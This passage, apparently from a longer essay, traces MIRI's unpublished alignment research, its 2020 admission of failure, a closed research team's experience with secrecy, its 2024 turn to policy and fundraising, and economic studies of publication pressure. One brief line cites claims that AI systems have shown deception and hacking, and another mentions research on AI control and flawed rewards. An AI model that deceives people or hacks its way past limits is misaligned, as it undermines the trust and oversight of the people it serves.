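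More than four-fifths of this money came from two funders. If the $1.1 million included the grants from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Long-Term Future Fund, all other donors gave about $700,000. MIRI could lose many small donors without much harm, but it could not easily have replaced Open Philanthropy. Nobody can say how much MIRI would have raised if it had kept publishing its research. Some donors like Larks would have kept giving, but their donations would have been small compared with the 2020 grant.

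### Reputation in place of papers

A group that no longer needs papers to raise money may need a good reputation with its funders instead, and this can also influence its research. Researchers might avoid projects that funders would think foolish, or hide disappointing results to keep the funders' trust. Having only two major funders would make this worse, because falling out with one could cost the group most of its budget.

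At MIRI this second pressure seems to have been weak. Open Philanthropy's money was for general support, and its committee asked for no particular results in its published explanations. The 2020 grant covered two years, which gave the researchers time to change direction. They could have hidden their disappointment, but Soares reported it two months before the largest grant, and MIRI announced the program's failure while that grant still had more than a year to run. MIRI then skipped its winter fundraiser because it wanted firmer plans before asking for money. It did not hold another until 2025, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser*.

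Funders put little pressure on MIRI, so they also did little to correct its course. Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI after Soares had publicly said that MIRI's biggest program was behind, and ten months before MIRI announced that the program had largely failed. The grant may still have been reasonable, since it also paid for agent foundations and other work, and anyone who funds hard problems should expect most attempts to fail. But according to the public record, the researchers decided to stop the program themselves, without being told to by their funders.

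MIRI had earned much of its reputation through public work. The logical induction paper won over the expert whose review led to the 2017 grant, and Open Philanthropy built on that grant when it funded the years of unpublished research. A new group with no published work could not have raised money in this way. Support based on reputation can free established researchers from the need to publish, but younger researchers usually have to publish first to earn it.

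## The admission of failure and a second closed project, 2020 to 2023

In December 2020, MIRI told its supporters that the unpublished program had made limited progress that year and that its research leaders were looking for more promising paths. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as the focus of their work. He did not report that any experiment or proof had refuted the theory, and he and many of his colleagues still had some hope for it. MIRI was open about the failure and began its short LessWrong summary with it.

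### Poor execution, a hard problem or a wrong theory

Soares was unsure whether MIRI had carried out the project badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the underlying theory was wrong. These causes call for different responses. A better-run team could rescue a project that failed through poor execution, but further work on a wrong theory would be wasted. If the problem was too hard, even capable researchers with a correct theory would need more time than they had.

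Soares gave up partly because the work was moving too slowly, given how soon he thought AGI might arrive and how difficult he thought alignment was. If a line of research needs another 20 years and AGI is 12 years away, the research will come too late for the first AGI systems even if every step is correct. The same people would do better to try something with a small chance of finishing in ten years. Soares gave no dates in 2020. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in the fall of 2023, their median estimate was nine years until AGI. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one researcher expected it to take 52.

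Any of the three causes could have made the project slow, and Soares gave up on it before he knew which one was responsible. Outsiders cannot tell either, because the research is still private. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the complaint that in some research areas nobody really knows what MIRI tried or why it failed. A researcher who had a similar idea in 2021 could not check whether MIRI had already found that it did not work.

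Some people who had worked on the program left MIRI because it was moving away from the research that suited them. Others tried to rescue the program or moved to different experiments. MIRI thought it might be able to rescue the program by finding mistakes in its approach, but time spent looking for them would delay the search for a better plan. It was also considering whether to house several approaches to alignment, commit to one new approach after a period of exploration, or carry ideas from the program into later work.

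After the failure, MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most proposals in the field and expected their own next projects to look unlike the popular ones. If the complaint about publication pressure is right, researchers who escape the pressure should react to failure this way, whereas a university group whose main project had failed after three years would have strong reasons to join an established line of work. MIRI's staff knew the alternatives fairly well, since Hubinger had publicly reviewed 11 of them that year, so their reaction is harder to explain as that of an isolated group that had never considered the alternatives properly.

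### No verdict on secrecy

Soares had expected the nondisclosure policy to speed up the research. In MIRI's December 2020 statement, he gave slow progress as a reason for moving on, but neither he nor MIRI said whether the policy had helped or hurt.

MIRI's later accounts contain no verdict either. In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI quoted Soares's admission and then described the following years without discussing secrecy. The closest thing to a retrospective is a set of comments by Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*. Speaking only for himself, he wrote that an ambitious research push had been "absolutely the right bet" although it had produced essentially nothing. He dated the push to 2020 and 2021, so he may have misdated the unpublished program or meant a later attempt. He also thought people slightly overestimated how much work MIRI had withheld for fear of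 speeding up AI, but he did not say whether withholding it had been wise.

Sabien added that MIRI's staff seem to be "actually pretty calibrated" about their projects' chances of success, meaning that about one in ten of the projects they rate at 10 percent should succeed. He gave no figures, and a few large projects would not be enough to test the claim. If MIRI correctly gave each of five projects a 10 percent chance, all five would fail with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, but they would also all fail if none had ever had a chance.

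### Publishing opinions in place of results

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a new research plan and did not find one it wanted to adopt. It continued to support agent foundations and what remained of the unpublished program on a smaller scale, but did not try to enlarge the agent foundations team. MIRI (2024) attributed its reduced need for money partly to these "scaled-back alignment research ambitions". Its yearly expenses fell from $7.7 million in 2020 to $5.4 million in 2022. On the LessWrong page *What is MIRI currently doing*, an outsider counted 11 people on the payroll and about $20 million in assets at the end of 2022. That would have been enough for more than three and a half years at that year's rate of spending, so MIRI could have funded a promising plan if it had found one.

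Meanwhile, MIRI became much more open about its views on strategy. MIRI (2021) collected a series of chatroom conversations between its researchers and people from other groups, and deliberately left the transcripts raw. Soares moderated the first of the main conversations, a debate between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo about how difficult alignment is. Paul Christiano and Rohin Shah also debated Yudkowsky about how AI would develop and how alignment might fail. MIRI's *February 2022 Newsletter* (2022) announced the last of the transcripts and invited readers to ask the participants questions on LessWrong.

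A MIRI employee explained the change in an online discussion in 2022. MIRI had become less confident about which path would lead to a good outcome, so it saw more value in candid conversation across the field. Yudkowsky and Soares also had more time to explain MIRI's views, since neither was still concentrating on alignment research. Soares had earlier objected to the time this took, but that objection was much weaker once the research had stalled.

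The conversations exposed MIRI's leaders to well-informed critics, which the unpublished program had mostly lacked. But the critics were responding to general views about AI and still could not examine the program. MIRI was also very pessimistic. Yudkowsky wrote in late 2021 that he saw no way out "through hard work alone", and MIRI said the whole field, including MIRI, had made little progress compared with what was needed. It thought any breakthrough would probably come from an unexpected direction.

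In *A challenge for AGI organizations*, Rob Bensinger relayed a request from Yudkowsky and Soares that Anthropic and DeepMind publish their plans for aligning AI. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with OpenAI's plan but praised the company for publishing it. MIRI had said openly that it had no promising plan at the time. But it was asking Anthropic and DeepMind for more openness than it had practiced with its own plan from 2017 to 2020.

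MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), its first since July 2022, announced that policy and public communication had become the institute's priority. Between the two issues, a small group at MIRI made another attempt at deconfusion research, also largely in private.

### Hebbar's team

Most of what the public knows about this group comes from *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Bird Concept, Kwa and Raemon, 2023). Bird Concept and Raemon, two LessWrong users, questioned Kwa in writing, and three of his teammates then added their own accounts. On the Effective Altruism Forum, Kwa described himself as a research contractor on "Vivek Hebbar's team at MIRI".

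Hebbar, Kwa and Peter Barnett started in September 2022. James Lucassen and Thomas Larsen joined around January 2023 from MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, and Jeremy Gillen joined in May. Kwa worked full time until March, then quarter time until the project ended in September 2023. None of them had much research experience. Barnett had a master's degree in physics, and according to Kwa nobody else had done research for more than a year and a half.

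Soares mentored the team, but the project was not his new plan for MIRI. As he remembered it, Hebbar had shown him some attempts to think concretely about a problem and suggested that Soares mentor him and some friends. Soares was happy to provide money but reluctant to give much personal attention, and they settled on occasional mentoring. He spent about four hours a day with the team for one week in every six.

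If those weeks had five working days, the team got about 20 hours of his time every six weeks, or a little over three hours a week on average. But if the team started in a wrong direction just after a visit, it might continue for five weeks before he noticed. Kwa would have preferred a short weekly meeting, which Soares said would be a greater burden on him. Barnett thought the team often lost months on work that Soares did not consider promising, and could have avoided this.

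The team began with what Soares calls the sharp left turn, the possibility that an AI system's abilities will carry over to new situations while its alignment does not. For example, a system trained on small tasks might later become able to make plans lasting years, but without the habits that had kept it safe on those tasks. The researchers asked how this would break various alignment proposals. Barnett recalled that they had hoped to write something as useful as the 2019 paper on learned optimization. They gradually moved to the more basic question of how an ideal reasoner pursues goals.

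### Building a model and watching it break

Soares taught the team to look for conflicting intuitions about whether something was possible, then study concrete cases and try to prove theorems until the conflict disappeared. Kwa had heard that researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI had worked in a similar way on inferring people's goals from their behavior. Theorems showed this was impossible in general, yet people often get a good idea of what someone wants by watching them. Those researchers soon progressed to theory and experiments, but Kwa said his team never did.

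One of the team's exercises was about free will. Asher drives past a cliff on the way to work and feels able to swerve off it. But if the universe is deterministic, Asher could not have swerved. Kwa saw this as just a confusion about the word "could", which can refer either to Asher's feeling of being able to swerve or to what happens when the universe runs forward. He later explained that stopping there loses something useful, because someone who holds on to both intuitions and works out the assumptions behind each may arrive at a new theory of how to make decisions. Kwa found it hardest to have productive intuitions in the first place.

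Gillen gave a more technical example, which he considered fairly typical. He wanted a very simple model of an agent that could learn more about the world without changing what its goal meant. He started with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which each variable's probability depends on those connected to it. In at least some cases, the agent could replace one part of the network with a more detailed version without changing the part that defined its goal.

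Barnett noticed that this agent could not plan to gather evidence. To decide whether an observation is worth making, an agent has to consider what it would do after each possible result. The model therefore needed a way to represent the agent's own future planning, which led to more patches and more problems. The team ended up rediscovering some of the reasons for MIRI's earlier work on logical induction and on trust in smarter successors. Gillen learned a lot from this, but he said it produced no insights that were new to other people.

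This is useful evidence about deconfusion research, partly because outsiders have no comparable example from the unpublished program. The researchers built small models, found exactly where the models failed, and tried again. But two of the researchers needed many steps to reach problems that MIRI had described publicly in 2014. The process is good training for a student but of little use to a field that needs answers quickly.

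### How the members judged the year

Kwa was "pretty underwhelmed" by the results. Most of the time, he said, the team examined a problem, decided it was intractable or irrelevant, and dropped it after a few days to a few months. He thought they had learned very little from the abandoned directions. He blamed the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and the difficulty of communicating with him.

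Gillen was much more positive about what he had learned, and said he had learned more than in any other part of his life. But he agreed that the project had failed if the goal was to solve any part of alignment, and he estimated that communication problems had roughly halved its speed. Barnett's view was between theirs. He was disappointed with the results but thought he had become much better at seeing why alignment proposals fail. He said the team had only properly understood what Soares wanted around June 2023, when it was too late.

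Hebbar was still fairly excited about a direction he had started at the end of June, and said it would not have existed without Soares's mentoring. He explained Kwa's frustration differently. An informal problem may depend on an intuition that one person has and cannot pass on, so that person can find it concrete enough to work on while everyone else finds it vague. Reviewers would have the same difficulty as teammates, which helps explain why such work is hard to publish.

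One of Kwa's observations directly supports the complaint about publication pressure. After talking to dozens of people at ICML, a major machine learning conference, he thought an average author there who ran into such an opaque problem would give up and do something else "that would yield a paper". But he did not think giving up was foolish, because some problems are too hard until someone knows which simplifying assumptions to make.

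Kwa's next step shows how difficult it is to separate these motives. He wanted projects with clearer feedback, and was most interested in interpretability and in control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are not aligned. In 2024 he published work on how training can go wrong when an AI system's reward is an imperfect measure of what people want. He had spent a year on a harder problem without any duty to publish, and left because he was not making progress. Someone judging only by his publications might think he had moved to an easier problem to get results.

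### Confidentiality in a stuck project

Soares withheld most of his detailed ideas about how AI works from the team because he thought they were close to insights that could help capabilities research. According to Kwa, Soares saw some benefit in sharing them but reasoned that good researchers could manage without them, and that the team was too unlikely to succeed to justify the risk. Kwa thought the project would probably have had a better chance with full access to Soares's ideas.

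The team treated its work as a closed circle. Members could share their own ideas as they saw fit, but they did not pass on Soares's without his approval. This rule was hard to follow because the project's purpose was to absorb his way of thinking. Before sharing anything, members would have needed a long conversation about which of their ideas came from his. Kwa said this strongly discouraged them from sharing at all.

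The researchers feared that Soares's way of thinking would spread from alignment researchers to OpenAI and speed up its work. Kwa later concluded that they had too little evidence for this and "should have shared more". In the comments, he very roughly estimated a 15 percent chance that the way of thinking was useful for building more powerful AI. If it was, he put the chance of it spreading at roughly 15 percent if the team was careful and 50 percent if the team talked to many people without publishing.

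Multiplying these gives a danger of about 2 percent for the careful team and 7.5 percent for the talkative one, so talking freely would add roughly five percentage points. Kwa had earlier been more confident in the methods and would have put the chance of usefulness at 45 percent, making the added danger about 16 points. The case for secrecy therefore weakened as the team lost confidence in its methods. Kwa warned that it is hard to tell a 10 percent chance from a 1 percent chance in such matters.

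The strongest evidence against the secrecy was the team's conversation, near the end of the project, with Buck Shlegeris, who no longer worked at MIRI. He pointed out so many problems with the research that Kwa would have left earlier had he heard them earlier. Above all, Shlegeris doubted that the team's ideas were different enough from those of other computer scientists to leave many easy discoveries. The team could have talked privately to him, or to someone equally discreet, in its first months, with much less risk than talking to many people.

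Kwa suggested reversing the usual order, so that a team works openly until it starts to get impressive results and only then goes private. He thought a breakthrough was unlikely to come all at once, so a team would have some warning. A commenter objected that early ideas can already contain the dangerous information. Kwa answered that machine learning researchers do not follow up everything they could deduce in theory, and that the first paper with impressive results is probably the one to hold back. This is a reasonable answer for technical results, though he admitted that a subtle way of thinking would be harder to handle.

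Kwa also corrected his account of what Soares had required. He had first written that keeping Soares's ideas private was a condition of working with him. He then added that Soares had demanded this only in a couple of cases, and that the team had generally preferred to ask because Soares's views differed from theirs. Soares replied that his agreement was with Hebbar, that the other members owed their discretion to Hebbar and his judgment, and that he had tried to tell the whole team this several times. He also denied being confident that his ideas would help capabilities research. He thought some of them might, but that most ideas do not work.

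If Soares is right, the researchers were more secretive than he had asked them to be. People who are unsure what a rule allows tend to be more cautious than it requires, especially if they believe a mistake could do great harm. Gillen, however, considered the requirements basically reasonable. Kwa became less worried about sharing most of the work after the year had produced nothing impressive.

Bird Concept recalled hearing former MIRI employees complain about being asked to build part of a project without knowing what it was for, and Kwa had heard similar things. Kwa's own team had the opposite problem, because nobody gave it defined pieces to build. The former employees' complaints are secondhand and undated. If they are about the unpublished program, secrecy inside MIRI may have contributed to poor execution, one of the causes that Soares could not rule out.

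### Whether early deconfusion is worth the effort

Kwa came to doubt that alignment research needs much early deconfusion. He thought new data might help more than further thinking about existing data. He noted that John von Neumann worked out from theory in the 1940s and 1950s that living things must pass on hereditary information in digital form, but researchers needed X-ray images of crystals to find the structure of DNA. Kwa also argued that physicists could have discovered relativity easily if they could have observed effects like the drift of clocks on GPS satellites.

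A commenter called aysja, who had studied neuroscience, defended the early stage. In aysja's view, theory usually tells researchers which facts to collect, and neuroscientists have gathered data at ever finer resolution for a century but still understand very little about the brain. The history of DNA also involves more theory than Kwa allowed. In 1944 the physicist Erwin Schrödinger argued that hereditary material must be an "aperiodic crystal", stable enough to last but irregular enough to carry information, and his book guided the people who later found the structure. Another commenter questioned the reasoning, since DNA in cells is not crystallized.

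Kwa had assumed that the hard part of relativity was finding the equations that relate measurements made by observers in motion, but he changed his mind. Hendrik Lorentz had those equations by 1904, and it still took Einstein to see what they meant. Kwa continued to think that deconfusion is highly valuable when a lack of theory is holding a field back, and less valuable once experiments and engineering are the main obstacles. Neither he nor aysja claimed to be certain which situation alignment research was in.

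## The turn to policy and communication, 2023 to 2026

In January 2024 MIRI announced that research was no longer its first priority. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive and former chief operating officer, wrote that the institute would concentrate on policy and communication. Its main aim was an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. Its communication work mostly served that aim. MIRI would continue to fund some alignment research, but it had grown more doubtful that the research would succeed unless governments first gave researchers more time.

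MIRI wanted governments to ban large new training runs, the long computations that produce advanced AI models, indefinitely and worldwide. Failing that, it wanted them to build an "off switch", the legal powers and technical means to stop a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided they had to. Bourgon wrote that such policy efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work.

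### Why MIRI changed course

MIRI had lost much of its hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind the early versions of ChatGPT, impressed some of its staff more than they had expected. These staff members now found it more plausible that someone could build a world-destroying AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms.

This judgment also weakens the case for the 2018 nondisclosure policy, because hiding new insights protects less if developers can build AGI without them. Soares had partly accepted this point in 2018, but Bourgon did not discuss it in the announcement.

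The other reason was that the public was more receptive than MIRI had expected. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* magazine for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs. Harlan Stewart of MIRI's communications team reported that the article was the most viewed page on the magazine's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic then signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That December, Bourgon was one of sixteen people at a US Senate forum on AI risk. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking everyone for their "p(doom)", slang for the probability that AI leads to catastrophe.

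All of this shows that people were paying attention, but not that they were willing to halt an industry. MIRI argued that even if policymakers were not receptive at first, groundwork laid early could be useful later if a serious but survivable AI disaster alarmed them.

In 2018 Soares had told readers that "we really genuinely don't mean outreach", referring mainly to efforts to win over researchers and strengthen the field. MIRI now wanted to reach politicians and the general public, so the new plan did not flatly contradict him. But Soares had expected good results to spread by themselves, and the new plan depended on persuading people who would never read technical work. The 2018 policy had spared staff from having to justify their views to wide audiences, and doing so was now a large part of their job.

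Yudkowsky and Soares went further than the institute. They believed that humanity should first make some people smarter, perhaps by running copies of human brains on computers, and leave technical alignment to them rather than attempt it with present human intelligence. MIRI noted that its staff differed in how hopeful they were about technical work.

### Thiergart's dissent

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, disagreed with the new order of priorities, and MIRI printed her objection in a footnote to the announcement. She accepted that a push for regulation could help in the short term, but she thought MIRI was better at research than at persuasion over the medium and long term. She therefore thought it should keep a substantial focus on research and hire more people to do experiments.

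She wanted a different kind of research from what MIRI had done before, namely technical work that regulators could use, above all on safety standards. To enforce a rule that limits dangerous AI systems, inspectors need a way to measure which systems are dangerous, and nobody had worked out how to do this scientifically. She considered this a priority for at least the next year or two, and thought MIRI could contribute theory by drawing on its experience with agent foundations.

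Thiergart also wanted to reach a different audience. MIRI planned to make more philosophical arguments to the public, but she thought the debate lacked strong technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, for government science advisers, regulators and decision makers at AI companies. She thought influencing the companies and building an academic consensus on the risks was more promising than hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years.

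An academic consensus requires papers that academics can check, so her dissent is partly an argument for publishing. One reader of the announcement raised the same issue, asking why MIRI set out its main views in forum posts when it needed to convince decision makers. Another answered that academic publishing takes ten to a hundred times as long as placing an article in the media. A third pointed out that MIRI had held these views for decades, so it had had time to publish them academically.

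Thiergart's doubts about quick regulatory success look reasonable so far. In an interview published in September 2026, Soares was still proposing the kind of agreement MIRI had called for in 2024. Exame's *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026) reports his proposal that the United States and China treat advanced AI chips like the material for nuclear weapons, with known locations and international monitoring. He thought such agreements often come quickly in a crisis, so the lack of one after nearly three years does not prove the strategy wrong.

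### The end of the agent foundations team

At the end of June 2024, the agent foundations team left MIRI. MIRI announced that Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues were "parting ways" with it to continue as independent researchers. Abram Demski, Garrabrant's co-author on "Embedded Agency", wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team as part of its change of strategy.

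By August, Demski had been out of a job for a little over a month and had no new funding. He had spent much of his research time that year on the discussions that led to the decision, and later on grant applications and job hunting. In 2018 Soares had promised applicants that they could do research without writing grant proposals. Demski no longer had that protection, and he had spent years on public, abstract work of a kind that grant committees find hard to judge.

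Some of the mathematical work continued outside MIRI. ALTER (2024), a nonprofit in Israel, reported that its American sister project had hired Alex Appel and another researcher while MIRI was moving away from mathematical AI safety. Appel had developed infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy and, under the name Diffractor, extended Garrabrant's finite factored sets.

### The new work

In 2024 MIRI replaced the old research with a Technical Governance Team. The team began with Thiergart and Peter Barnett, who had come from Vivek Hebbar's closed research group, and MIRI hoped to expand it to five to eight people by the end of the year. It studies the technical side of regulation. For example, it looked for weaknesses in the policies in which AI companies promise to add safeguards as their models become more capable. It also answers government consultations, and MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024)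 mentions one by the US Office of Management and Budget on how the government buys AI. Later the team studied whether governments could monitor the computing power needed for advanced AI, and in 2025 it published a draft international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence.

In May 2024 MIRI (2024) stated its communications team's objective as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide "before it is too late". The team's largest project was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares that appeared in September 2025. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods anything like the present ones, everyone on Earth will die. The book became a *New York Times* bestseller. MIRI reported that several members of Congress had found it valuable, though MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect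 with confidence.

MIRI's main work is now public but not much easier to evaluate. Although anyone can read the book or the draft agreement and judge the arguments, it is hard to tell whether these texts have made a halt more likely, since politicians may change their minds for many reasons.

In December 2025 *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* asked donors for $6 million. MIRI did not know how many of the donors who had funded its alignment research would also fund policy and communication work. A year earlier, it had suggested that the new strategy might be easier to fund because the case for it was much simpler and less technical. Individual donors gave $1.8 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million in matching money, for a total of $3.4 million, 57 percent of the target. MIRI called this its largest fundraiser, which is true only if the matching money is included, since it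 had raised $2.5 million in 2017.

About 350 donors gave to the fundraiser, roughly as many as in 2017 and 2018. The 155 who had given before supplied 62 percent of the money, so many old supporters had accepted the change, and MIRI had also found 195 new ones. In early 2026, an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook whose fortune pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants, gave $10 million. These two gifts came to almost four times as much as the fundraiser, and MIRI said its reserves had roughly tripled. The institute had given up secret research as its main activity but still relied on a few rich supporters.

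MIRI also still wanted freedom from accounting for each project. When a reader of the appeal asked for a list of recent projects with their costs, Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, replied that MIRI wanted to try many unusual things without justifying every one. He thought donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give MIRI less. Under the 2018 policy this freedom had come with secrecy, but MIRI now claimed it for work that was mostly public.

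At the end of 2025 the communications team had about seven full-time members, including Soares and Yudkowsky, and MIRI planned to hire more people in 2026. It expected to spend around $8 million that year, slightly more than its previous peak in 2020. It still supported a small amount of alignment research. By September 2026 MIRI had started AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI, and was publishing policy memos, including one that collected Chinese statements in favor of international cooperation. Soares remained president. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026), he wanted governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI while researchers continued developing specialized systems, such as those for cancer research.

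### A failed institute or a slow field

A critic can read the turn to policy as further evidence against working without publishing. MIRI had money, capable people and almost no duty to publish, but its main program failed, it looked for another plan for two years without finding one, and it left research for advocacy.

MIRI attributes its turn to policy and communication to alignment research "both at MIRI and in the larger field" having gone far too slowly to prevent disaster. Most of the larger field publishes its results. If MIRI is right, publishing had not brought other researchers close to a solution either, and the turn has little to do with how MIRI did its research.

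MIRI's decision to end its support for the agent foundations team is evidence for this explanation. The team had published steadily, and Sabien later called it a "slam dunk at the time". If MIRI's leaders had decided that secrecy ruined the unpublished program, they would naturally have expanded the research that was already public. They gave up on both public and unpublished research because they thought neither would be ready soon enough.

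On the other hand, the people who judged the whole field too slow had seen their own program fail, and failing is more comfortable when everyone else fails too. They had a low opinion of most other alignment research well before 2020, so they did not invent it afterward as an excuse. But because they already held that opinion, their verdict on the field is not new evidence that outsiders can weigh against the failure.

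MIRI began to scale back its alignment research in late 2020, more than two years before the public response that made policy look promising. This timing suggests that the failure of the unpublished program left MIRI's leaders free to do something else, and the events of 2023 gave them a reason to choose policy. They would hardly have dropped a thriving research program for podcasts and Senate forums, so the turn to policy probably depended on the failure. The turn therefore adds almost nothing to the evidence against closed research, because anyone who has already counted the failure would be counting it twice.

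The two leaders also drew different lessons about what holds the field back. Soares had written that alignment was probably a fairly normal scientific problem, and that he had little hope because nobody seemed to be working on the hard parts. This resembles the complaint about publication pressure, and it implies that more researchers free to choose hard problems would help, given enough time. Yudkowsky wrote that the present civilization would not solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, because it and its "academic bureaucracy" could not tell real progress from bogus progress. If he is right, freeing researchers from publication pressure would not be enough, because hardly anyone could tell which of them had succeeded.

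### Objections from readers

A commenter on the 2024 announcement thought MIRI had far too little evidence to justify giving up. The commenter estimated that only about 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions.

Shared assumptions limit what can be learned from a group's failure. Suppose 20 researchers each have an independent 10 percent chance of success. The chance that all of them fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so a complete failure would be surprising and would suggest that the problem is harder than it looked. If all 20 instead rely on one framework that has a 10 percent chance of being right, they will all fail at least 90 percent of the time, and their failure is weak evidence about what someone with a different framework could do.

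The commenter compared them with late nineteenth-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether because they assumed that absolute rest existed. Progress can seem impossible when everyone has the wrong concepts, and then come suddenly from somebody who appeared to be "doing some weird thing over there". The commenter wanted more people to develop their own angles on the problem, and worried that fewer would do so because of the move toward policy and established research agendas. Another reader complained that MIRI had already demoralized many young people who might have tried.

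This argument supports part of the complaint about publication pressure, because a person pursuing an unusual idea will have few papers to show before the breakthrough. But it also counts against closed groups, because a team that chooses members for their shared outlook and discusses its ideas mainly internally is likely to produce attempts that fail for the same reasons. The commenter recommends having many researchers who think differently, which one institute could not have provided by hiding its work.

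Wei Dai, who had argued with MIRI about its strategy for many years, objected to its confidence. In 2011 he had urged it to put human enhancement before building aligned AI. He recalled that MIRI disagreed mainly because it was overconfident that it could quickly solve both AI capabilities and alignment. MIRI now agreed with him about enhancement, but he thought it was probably overconfident again, this time about how hard alignment is. He doubted that anyone could be so sure so far in advance.

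Dai thought there was more than enough risk to justify something like a pause. He put the chance of losing most of the future's value through a failure of alignment at about one half, and the chance of losing it in some other way even if alignment succeeds at about one half, which together make a loss about 75 percent likely. But he was concerned about MIRI building its whole campaign on the difficulty of alignment. If researchers then made real progress, or progress that most people could not distinguish from it, MIRI would lose its credibility, and other people calling for a pause might lose theirs too.

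The commenter orthonormal answered that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. A reply on MIRI's behalf agreed. Its writer was comfortable relying on the premise that nobody would solve alignment in time, and would be much less keen on government intervention without that premise.

Critics of the 2025 book made a similar charge. Reviewing it in *Asterisk* magazine, Clara Collier argued that Yudkowsky had formed his views when researchers wrote AI programs by hand, and that he and Soares had reached the same conclusions about neural networks, which work quite differently. Sabien answered that the type of AI system had never been central to MIRI's argument, and claimed that events were bearing out MIRI's core predictions, such as deception and hacking by AI systems. Those predictions concern the danger of AI, so they could all be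 right even if MIRI was wrong about how long a solution would take.

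## Evidence from other researchers under less pressure to publish

MIRI is a single institute, and it changed several things at once. Economists have studied much larger groups of scientists and inventors, and their work helps to separate the effects of not having to publish from the effects of secrecy. They have mostly studied biology and wartime engineering, where results are far easier to count than in alignment research.

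### Biologists with time to fail

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares two ways of funding life science research. The US National Institutes of Health usually fund a specific project for three to five years, and a scientist whose project disappoints may lose the grant. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research organization, funds people instead of projects. It appoints scientists for five years, usually renews them at least once, and lets them change direction without asking. If it doesn't renew them, it funds them for two more years while they wind down their work.

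The Hughes institute picks scientists who are already outstanding, so simply comparing them with other scientists would mostly measure how well the institute selects. Azoulay and his co-authors therefore compared 73 scientists appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes but had no Hughes appointment. They gave more weight to the prize winners whose records most resembled those of the Hughes scientists, and they looked at how each group's output changed over time. Suppose the Hughes scientists went from four papers a year to seven while similar prize winners went from four to five. The method would then attribute two of the three extra papers to the appointment.

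A Hughes appointment raised a scientist's output by an estimated 39 percent and the number of their papers among the most cited 1 percent by an estimated 96 percent, so a larger share of their papers were big successes. Their topics also changed in ways that suggest they were exploring new lines of research.

The Hughes scientists also had 35 percent more flops, meaning papers cited less than the least cited of their own earlier papers. Azoulay and colleagues took this as a sign that the scientists were taking more risks. But total output rose by about the same proportion, so the share of flops hardly changed, which weakens this evidence.

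This evidence is the best support for the complaint about publication pressure, because it concerns the kind of work scientists choose when they have time to fail. But the Hughes scientists got generous budgets, expert feedback and prestige as well as longer funding and more freedom, so it doesn't show which part of the appointment mattered. They were also still under some pressure, though less than their colleagues, because the institute judged them on their work when their terms ended, and they kept publishing.

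Citations are also an awkward measure here because they reflect what other scientists in the field found useful. Yudkowsky's version of the complaint is that a whole field can reward work on the wrong problems, and in such a field the most cited papers would be about those problems.

### Races for protein structures

Publication pressure can also affect how carefully scientists work on a problem once they have chosen it. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, studied this in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Since the late 1990s, most journals and funders have required researchers to deposit the structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that held nearly 150,000 by 2018.

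Hill and Stein start with a model of two scientists who are working on the same project and cannot see each other's progress. More time improves the result but increases the risk that the rival publishes first. If a project has potential P and the scientist spends time m on it, the expected reward is

e^(−rm) · P · Q(m) · [π·a + (1 − π)·b],

where Q(m) is the quality reached, π is the chance of finishing first, and a and b are the shares of credit for first and second place. The term e^(−rm) makes later rewards worth less.

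The cost of coming second is smaller than many scientists fear. In a companion study, Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost a race received 21 percent fewer citations. Even so, a loss of that size can be enough to make people hurry. Suppose that six months of work achieves 80 percent of a project's possible value and nine months achieves 85 percent. A scientist without a rival, and in no hurry for the reward, would take nine months. Now suppose there is a rival, that stopping at six months gives a 75 percent chance of winning, and that waiting until nine gives 25 percent. If second place earns 79 percent of the credit, the expected reward is

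- 80 × (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.79) ≈ 76 for six months,
- 85 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.79) ≈ 72 for nine months.

The scientist stops early, so the structure is worse than it could have been. Important projects attract more rivals, so the model predicts that scientists will rush those projects the most.

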